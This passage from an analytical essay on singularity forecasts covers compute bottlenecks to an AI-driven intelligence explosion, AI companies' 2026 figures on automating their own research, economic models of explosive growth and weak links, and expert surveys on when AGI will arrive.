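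Economists at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that any acceleration from software alone would last only until computing ran short. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they added that they knew of no good estimate of the key number. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour can readily replace computing, but in the version that allows for the growing size of the largest experiments, it can't. They had too little data to choose between the two versions.

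The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also lets existing computers run more experiments. If a new training method halves the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Effective labour and effective computing then both double, so the factor-of-three correction no longer applies.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to experiments. With r at 1.39 and computing weighted at two thirds, it still accelerates if about 60% of each gain carries over. Below that, it slows down. So two people who accept the same history of AI progress can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the share is 40% and the other 80%.

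In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson argues that whether human-level AI would speed up its own improvement depends on how large a model researchers need to test new methods. If methods discovered on small models also work on large ones, researchers can do most of their searching with little computing power. If the most important advances show their value only on very large models, every serious test uses a large part of a company's computers, and more efficient software doesn't help much because the largest models keep growing too.

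The stock of computers can also grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors at once. Advances in one sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity in the mathematical sense within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if further tasks are automated fast enough. Six years is longer than 17 months, but this route doesn't depend on software alone. It does require faster research to lead quickly to more factories and chips, which is easier to assume in an abstract model than to achieve in practice.

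On present evidence, the case for an explosion driven by software alone is weaker than the figure of 1.39 suggests. Most of the support for r above one comes from counts of papers, and the largest known correction would lower every central estimate below one. But that correction assumes that better software does not reduce the resources that experiments need, which is surely too pessimistic.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

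The feedback loop can't run by itself until AI does most of the research. By the companies' own accounts, AI's share of that work is growing rapidly. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic says it used its own models to make these ratings. According to Anthropic figures reported by Dong, AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved for use in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025.

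In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. Even so, AI systems have improved quickly. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) observed that AI systems then struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

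OpenAI also found that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. An agent can spend a day on work that a person would have finished in an hour or never started, so this ratio doesn't mean that the company had quadrupled its research staff. Li and colleagues stress that such figures don't measure effective research labour or r. OpenAI warns in its report that the amount of computing grew over the same period and that human steering and other bottlenecks still matter.

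All of these figures are self-reported, and the companies have commercial reasons to look advanced. A more basic problem is that the figures measure how much of the work AI does, while the dispute is about the speed of progress. As in Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks, the work left to people limits the gain. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, a project would be only 1.35 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% instantly. A company could therefore report a steeply rising share for years before the pace changed much, and then see it change quickly as the last human tasks disappeared.

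Checking the work may be one of those last tasks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Li and colleagues recount that the company withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. That is a small fraction, but people may find more errors as they read the rest. AI research also has few proofs that a computer can check line by line. If an AI produces ideas faster than anyone can test them, it adds less to E than the number of ideas suggests.

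*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes two views of the present situation. Some observers think the early stages of Good's feedback loop have begun. Others compare AI in research to the spreadsheet, which replaced paper and made accountants faster but did not improve itself. The 2026 figures fit both views, because they are strong evidence that AI can take over research tasks but weak evidence about whether progress then accelerates.

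### A test with computing held constant

Progress could speed up today just because companies buy more chips. To settle whether AI research accelerates itself, someone would have to measure several consecutive doublings of software quality while AI did nearly all the research and the stock of computers stayed the same. With r at 1.39, the first four doublings would take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. With r at 0.8, they would take about 4.5, 5.2, 6.0 and 6.8 months.

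Random timing could hide the difference between those patterns. If each doubling came as a single jump at a random moment, the ideal observer imagined by Li and colleagues would need to see nine doublings to tell the patterns apart, and by then less than a tenth of the expected time to the blow-up would remain. Smaller steps reveal acceleration earlier, so a company running the test should record small improvements as they happen rather than wait for the next big model.

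Parts of the test are possible before AI can do all the research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much the software improves under each, and checking whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. A reader of their article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing whole research jobs, such as its inability to keep learning while in use. Studying those obstacles would address when AI could take over the research, but not what happens afterwards, which the random budgets would address. A test at the largest scale would be expensive because it needs as many computers as the largest training runs, and only a few companies have them.

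## Whether more capable AI would bring explosive economic growth

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about economic growth. World output rises by about 3% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth in advanced economies to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that the coming decade could see 30% or more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite both forecasts and call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll, who bet against MacAskill in the 2026 wager, and his fellow economist Alex Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that it would spread to the whole economy.

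### Workers that a company can copy

A company could copy an AI worker in minutes if it had a computer to run the copy on, and it could buy that computer with what earlier copies had earned. Davidson argues that this would restore the feedback loop between people and ideas, which he thinks smaller families broke in about 1880. Growth sped up while that loop was working, so he expects it to speed up again if AI can replace people in both production and research. Growth has been steady since about 1900, but he thinks 120 years is too little evidence to rule out another acceleration.

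Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined three ways AI could make growth about ten times faster. First, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Second, automating many tasks within a few years would cause a jump in output. Third, a workforce that grows with output would bring back increasing returns. Doubling both workers and equipment would then more than double output, because the extra workers would also have ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that these didn't decisively rule out explosive growth.

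A rough calculation suggests that explosive growth would take more than replacing workers with machines. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output, investment takes 20% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 20% ÷ 3 − 5%, or about 1.7% a year. If machines replaced every worker but each unit of capital produced no more than before, output would also grow by only about 1.7% a year.

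Cheap AI workers could raise the output from each unit of capital. In a standard growth model where a third of income goes to capital, multiplying the workforce by eight multiplies output by four. Capital would then grow by 80% ÷ 3 − 5%, or about 22% a year, and output would grow at the same rate if the AI workforce did too.

Technology never improves in this example, so explosive growth doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The Dwarkesh Podcast later introduced Erdil and Besiroglu as convinced that explosive growth is coming, although they find an intelligence explosion implausible. It also gave their timelines as 2045 or later, which would leave at most a few years for growth to take off before 2050.

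Both men had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI. Its paper *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth may pass 20% a year when AI has taken over only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50–70% of them. Epoch's researchers had expected their model to produce explosive growth, but not so early. Even so, AI would have to be able to replace workers in most jobs, according to Coefficient Giving, the funder that publishes Davidson's report.

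### Weak links

The calculation with eight times as many workers assumes that an economy can make fairly good use of extra labour even when other things are scarce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, are less optimistic. In their model, a machine can fully replace a person at any single task, but doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". For example, a house needs both a design and a roof, and extra designs don't make up for a missing roof.

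They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. (Nordhaus's elasticity was between capital and labour in the whole economy.) With tasks in two groups, output then follows

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where Y is total output, X is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, Z is the output of all other tasks, and a and b are constants. The two terms on the right are in the same proportion as the amounts people spend on each group. If AI can supply X without limit, a/X falls to zero. When those tasks accounted for half of spending, the right-hand side halves, so total output doubles. When they accounted for 90%, only a tenth of the right-hand side remains and output rises tenfold.

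| Share of output from tasks that become free | Output if nothing else changes | Output if displaced workers and equipment move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Half | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti calculate the gains in the middle column, where the workers and equipment that AI displaces add nothing to the remaining tasks. In the right-hand column, all of them move to those tasks and are just as productive there. A real economy would probably fall somewhere between, because a displaced accountant can't rewire a house without training.

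Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Cognitive work accounts for a much larger share. Workers receive about two thirds of US output, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely at a computer. An AI that supplied unlimited amounts of this work would raise output by only 50%. The gain falls to 14% if the elasticity is 0.25, while output more than triples if it is 0.75.

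AGI that could do only intellectual work would therefore leave most of the economy's weak links in place. It could still lead to explosive growth if it also helped people build machines for the remaining work.

### A large gain can mean modest growth

Output growing at 20% a year rises tenfold in just under 13 years. A tenfold rise from 2026 to 2050 would mean average growth of about 10% a year. The 50% gain from free cognitive work would produce 20% annual growth only if AI took over all that work in just over two years.

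Moll and Imas recommend starting with the level of income, by estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich implies growth of 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich implies 16.6%. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas think most people who started with the level would predict much slower growth than people who started with the rate.

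But growth in the fastest years is higher than the average, and a single year of 20% growth is enough to pass Nordhaus's threshold. New technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose AI brings a tenfold gain along an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, and the middle 80% of the climb takes 15 years. Growth from AI would average 13% a year over that period and peak at about 18%. Adding ordinary growth of 3% would bring the peak year above 20%.

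How quickly AI takes over tasks also helps to reconcile Epoch AI's result with weak links. If AI made 30% of tasks free and everyone it displaced moved to other work, output would roughly double. If that took four years, growth would average about 19% a year, then slow again unless AI went on to take over more tasks. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares such one-off gains to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Output per hour then stayed higher, but its growth slowed again.

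### How quickly the weak links could disappear

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with machines gradually taking over tasks in production and research. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In their main version, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth still eventually explodes.

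The explosion comes late. Output per person is only 4% higher in 2040 than with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. Between those dates, the acceleration adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. The other two versions look almost the same for the next 75 years.

Even full automation starts this slowly, so the delay must come from tasks that machines haven't taken over yet rather than tasks they will never do. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the US record since 1950. They call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. A more serious doubt is whether that record applies to AGI, which could take over many kinds of tasks at once. In the past, engineers usually had to design a separate machine or program for each kind.

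Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", from another version of the paper, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

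Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### Would people buy more of what AI makes?

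Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model with innocent-looking numbers can produce an AI-driven explosion. They then list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
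- Technology improves explosively because AI does the research.

The last condition looks too strict, because cheap AI workers could in principle bring 22% growth without any new technology. The condition about spending is harder to avoid because, as in Nordhaus's analysis, each product counts towards growth in proportion to what people spend on it. If automated products double in quantity every year but receive only 5% of spending, and everything else grows by 1%, total growth is about 6%.

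Trammell argues that, when growth is measured this way, general-purpose robots that build more robots might make people vastly better off without an explosion in GDP, or might make GDP explode without improving people's lives as much.

The economist John Quiggin makes a related argument about demand. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he responds to the debate over Moll and Imas's post by republishing his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He thinks the review already contained the relevant analysis, in which the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to a fall in price. If the elasticity is above one, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, so computing becomes a larger part of the economy and raises overall growth. If it is below one, they spend less, and computing eventually becomes almost free but contributes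 almost nothing to growth.

In the original review, *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), Quiggin used communications to show how fast growth can become. Productivity there had grown by 4 or 5% a year for decades, but around 1990 the rate jumped to about 70% a year in the parts engineers could digitise. Even a few years of such growth across most of the economy would be transformative. He called the boundary between the two outcomes a "knife-edge", because growth stays near 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one.

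In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. He adds that nobody can be sure, and that superintelligent agents would grow fast enough to take over the economy. Past demand for computers is a poor guide to that possibility because earlier computers couldn't do a person's whole job. An AI that could would compete for the money firms now pay in wages, which is far more than they spend on computing.

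Lost wages might also reduce demand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who would buy the extra output if AI did most of the work and workers' share of income collapsed. Firms that expected weak sales might stop investing, and the economy could shrink. This could happen only if the owners of the machines spent and invested too little of the income that shifted to them from workers.

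### Physical work, energy and rules

Much work still involves moving things or looking after people. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts manufacturing, law and banking at about 20% of the US and British economies, so doubling productivity in all of them would raise total output by only 20%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 and workers did not move between them, the gain would be about 11%. The calculation assumes that AI does little for care, construction and hospitality. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot but much less so for capable robots, which AGI could help design. Factories would still need time to build robots in large numbers.

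Energy could slow this down. The same article warns that data centers may push up electricity prices, which would feed into inflation and keep interest rates high, making other investment more expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues more broadly that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it uses now to produce 30 times as much GDP. Growth of 20% a year would reach that level in about 19 years. This is a good reason to doubt that such growth could last for decades, but it doesn't rule out a shorter burst.

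Even when a machine can do a task, the law may require a person to do it or approve it. Large companies also have to reorganise their data, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* points out that redesigning factories around electric power took decades. It adds that people in richer societies tend to choose more leisure, so some of AI's benefits could come as shorter working weeks. More leisure would limit output much less if machines did nearly all the work.

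### Firms' use of AI and its effect so far

*AI anxiety* reports that fewer than one in five US business establishments used AI early in 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. If the share kept rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, it would reach 90% around the end of 2037. Even then, many of those firms might be using AI for only a few tasks.

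AI's effect on economic output is still small. *The pause before the gale* (Faster, Please!) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI investment, including its productivity benefits, will add a little over 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2026–27. Raising growth from 3% to 20% would require an increase about forty times as large.

Official figures can overstate or understate AI's effect on the economy. GDP includes the huge sums that companies spend on AI equipment, which can exaggerate AI's immediate contribution. But the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training models as a current expense rather than as investment, and that GDP can miss some of the wider gains in productivity.

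Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, sees very little productivity growth in the four years since ChatGPT launched. He recalls Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers raised productivity in the 1990s, but only for a while. This record supports forecasts of slow adoption but is weaker evidence about AGI, because the AI that firms have used so far mostly helps workers with parts of their jobs.

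### What economists forecast

*AI's phony war?* (Faster, Please!) reports that the US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect growth of less than 2% a year over the next decade, while Goldman Sachs expects slightly more than 2%. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In a reply cited by Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points, which is ten times as high but would still leave growth in single digits. None of these forecasts assumes that AGI will arrive.

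The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the general public how economic growth would respond to different levels of AI progress. According to Noahpinion's *Roundup #80*, all four groups had similar expectations of what AI would be able to do by 2030, but only the AI experts predicted a major acceleration in growth. Even in the most optimistic scenario, these experts expected just 5.3% a year. Some economists said that tasks needing people would hold back the rest of the economy, or that the benefits would take decades to arrive. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and political instability.

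Those answers contrast sharply with the 58% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to a year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. The questions differ, though. Someone can expect growth of about 5% and still think there is a fair chance of one extreme year within a 15-year period.

Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast. Their period ends in 2041 at the latest, so it doesn't cover most of the 2040s. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* describes a scenario with much faster growth, *AI 2040*, in which output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, making the economy about 48 times its 2031 size. The newsletter describes the scenario's economics as much less believable than its technology.

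### What would settle the matter

The most useful measurement would be how long general-purpose machines take to produce output worth their full cost, including the power stations, factories and other equipment they need. If an economy no longer needed workers, reinvested half of its output and lost 5% of its capital each year, it would grow 20% a year with a payback time of two years, but only 5% with a payback time of five. Researchers could start measuring this as soon as a few factories or mines ran almost entirely without people.

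How people divide their spending would show how strong the weak links are. If AI kept getting cheaper but people spent a growing share of their money on work that only humans could do, that would support Jones's view. If AI's share of spending rose instead, the whole economy's growth rate would move closer to that of the automated part.

Growth also depends on how quickly firms automate tasks. Jones and Tonetti could compare their simulation with the number of tasks firms actually automate each year. If firms kept automating at close to the historical pace after AGI arrived, 20% growth by 2050 would be very unlikely. If they automated several decades' worth of tasks within a few years, including physical work, past growth would no longer be a good reason to expect slow growth.

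## What forecasts say about 2050 under each definition

Most published forecasts of a singularity are really forecasts of AGI. Survey respondents estimate when machines will match or beat people at their work, and users of forecasting platforms also predict how fast the economy will grow afterwards. The other two definitions have far fewer forecasts. Kurzweil's 2045 is one man's calculation, and the dates for a vertical asymptote come from fitted curves.

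The newest large survey of AI researchers is the fourth in a series that AI Impacts began in 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median date from participants in the group's 2025 forecasting survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026.

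| Source and date of answers | Event | Median date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI beats people at every cognitive task | 2030 | Above 50% |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | About 2029–2031 | Not asked |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, on a test that includes robotics | October 2032 | Above 50% |
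| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Above 50% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | Below 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | About 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | A little above 40% |
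| Metaculus, October 2025 | A year of 30% world growth within 15 years of human-level AI | None | 58% within the 15 years, if human-level AI arrives |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | People extend their minds millions of times over | About 2045 | Not given |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | A fitted curve reaches its critical date | About 2052 | Not given |

The Cybernews date is the median answer, because the poll counted how many researchers gave each answer and didn't ask them for probabilities. In it, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. But 52% also thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened. With only 103 answers, chance could shift these shares by up to ten percentage points.

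*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes an older Epoch AI model that estimates how much computing "transformative AI" would need. The term usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. With Epoch's default inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Those inputs extend past trends, and Epoch's staff didn't present the result as their considered opinion.

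### Reading a conditional median

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is conditional. The institute asked its panelists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it happened at all. The overall chance of it happening by a given year is therefore the 80% multiplied by the conditional chance for that year.

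| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, so the experts' answers imply that AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not. The institute nevertheless headed this result "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

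The 40% is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers and may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100, with median arrival dates, if it does, of 2080, 2035 and 2050. The middle answers are again 80% and 2050, which suggests 40%. But if the first expert puts 20% of their chance before 2050 and the second puts 75% of theirs there, the three experts' overall chances of AGI before 2050 are 19%, 60% and 15%, with a median of 19%. Real panelists who think AGI is likely probably also tend to expect it sooner, which would bring the true median closer to 40%.

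The forecast event also depends on the panel's judgment. If an AI met the definition in 2048 but most panelists did not accept it until 2052, AGI would exist by 2050 but the event would not have happened by then. The event would also not happen if the developer never sold its AGI, since the definition requires a commercial product. The chance that somebody has built such a system by 2050 could therefore be higher than the chance that the panel agrees on it, or lower if panelists accept a system that falls short in a few occupations.

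titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raised the same problem with an earlier question, which asked panelists to predict one another's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute then reworded its report, as readers note in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts has asked about full automation in two ways, defining it as the point when machines can do either every *task* or every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself a qualification. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which random groups of researchers were asked these questions, with 1,714 answering about tasks and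 774 about occupations.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every survey, the researchers expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. Before the occupation question, respondents had to give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop worker and AI researcher) and name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical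 work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

The way researchers gave their answers mattered too. A randomly chosen half received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For the task question in 2023, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's was 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, which produces the widely quoted date of 2047. The first group's answers imply that machines will probably beat people at every task by 2050, and the second group's imply that they probably won't.

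The published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three people out of five give an event a 60% chance by 2045 and the other two give it 10%, the average is 40%, so AI Impacts would report a date after 2045, even though most of the group thinks the event is likely by then.

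The choice of respondents is a smaller problem. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years earlier than the rest. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

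### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts also asks researchers what would follow once machines could do every task. One question is about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2023 the median researcher gave this argument about an even chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct, and the median was in the same range in 2016 and 2022.

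The median researcher in 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. The median chance of AI vastly better than people at all professions, which is close to superintelligence, was 10% within two years of that same point and 60% within 30.

Based on these answers, superintelligence by 2050 looks much less likely than human-level AI by 2050. If machines mastered every task in 2042, the latest median date, superintelligence would have to follow within eight years. If the chance of superintelligence rises smoothly from 10% after two years to 60% after thirty, it would be between 20% and 30% after eight.

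Most of these answers have hardly changed since 2016, while the expected date for machines that can do every task is now almost two decades earlier. Researchers seem to have taken recent progress as evidence that human-level AI will come sooner, but not about what would happen after that. That is reasonable if they think the feedback has yet to begin. It also means the middle answers in 2023 came from people who had not seen AI do a substantial share of AI research.

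Despite the agreement on "about even", the 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether an explosion is possible at all.

In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers said AI could already improve itself with little human help, and 3% said it never would. 6% thought superintelligence already existed. So at least some of them believe the feedback loop has started but has not led to superintelligence.

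### How expert dates have moved

The survey that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* had an easier standard. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of the roughly 550 people they asked, 170 answered, and the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

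The figure of 2040 depends heavily on one group. People who had attended two conferences on AGI and its risks in Oxford supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. One of these groups, made up of 29 of the most cited authors in AI, had a median of 2050 and gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, compared with 90% among the conference-goers.

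People who thought the idea was confused may not have answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, declined to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the missing answers would have changed the result.

Earlier polls varied widely. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 41% of those who voted said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines would never do so. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference estimated when AI could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and their median answer was 2045. The results probably differ more because of who attended than because of anything that happened between the two polls.

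Müller and Bostrom mention an old suspicion that experts always place human-level AI about 25 years ahead. Their own result was 27 or 28 years. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit this pattern, because the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell by 27 years in eight years, from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

The change is even larger between the two series. In 2012–13, experts gave 2040 as the date for AI that could do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. In 2024, researchers gave 2042 for machines that could do everything better and more cheaply than anyone. The later forecast is for a far harder achievement at almost the same date, although the two surveys asked different groups of people.

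*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, quotes Müller and Bostrom's definition when it describes the 2023 survey. That makes 2047 look like a date for AI that does most jobs adequately, but the researchers were answering a question about AI that does every task.

### Forecasts of growth and wider change

For Nordhaus's definition, Metaculus forecasts a 58% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI, so the chance by 2050 also depends on when that AI arrives. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before October 2032, as on Metaculus, the 15 years after any such arrival would end by October 2047. That gives a 29% chance of 30% growth by then, and later arrivals would add something to the chance by 2050. With the Forecasting Research Institute's 40% chance of AGI by 2050, the result is at most 23%, because many of the 15-year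 periods would run past 2050.

Both calculations assume, perhaps wrongly, that the questions mean the same thing by human-level AI and that the chance of fast growth doesn't depend on when it arrives. The institute's definition sets a higher standard for office work than Metaculus's, so an AI that met it might affect the economy more. Growth would also be more likely to pass Nordhaus's 20% than 30%. Even so, anyone who accepts the panel's date for AGI would need a very high estimate of its economic effect to think 20% growth likely by 2050. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, economists generally expect growth of no more than 4% a year even if AI advances rapidly.

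The institute's panel also forecast AI's effect on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by how much they change society. This question comes closest to the loose sense of "singularity" as a transformation of human life. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Adding the last two gives about a one-in-three chance of a change at least as great as farming by 2040, a decade before 2050. The scale covers far more than economic growth, and two people could disagree in 2040 about which level AI had reached.

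### How forecasts have fared

No one can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but recent shorter-term forecasts about AI have tended to be too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that result in July 2025.

The panel's 2026 predictions also went out of date quickly. The institute asked the experts to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven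 months of the year left.

The 2023 survey may contain a larger error. Researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by 2045. If one of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 meets that standard, their estimate was about 19 years too late.

Participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey did better. They were about right on benchmarks, although they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated public attention to AI. Their median forecast for human-level AI was 2030. Their success over one year is a point in their favour, but forecasting human-level AI also requires predicting when systems that score well on benchmarks will do real work reliably, which a year of good benchmark forecasts doesn't test.

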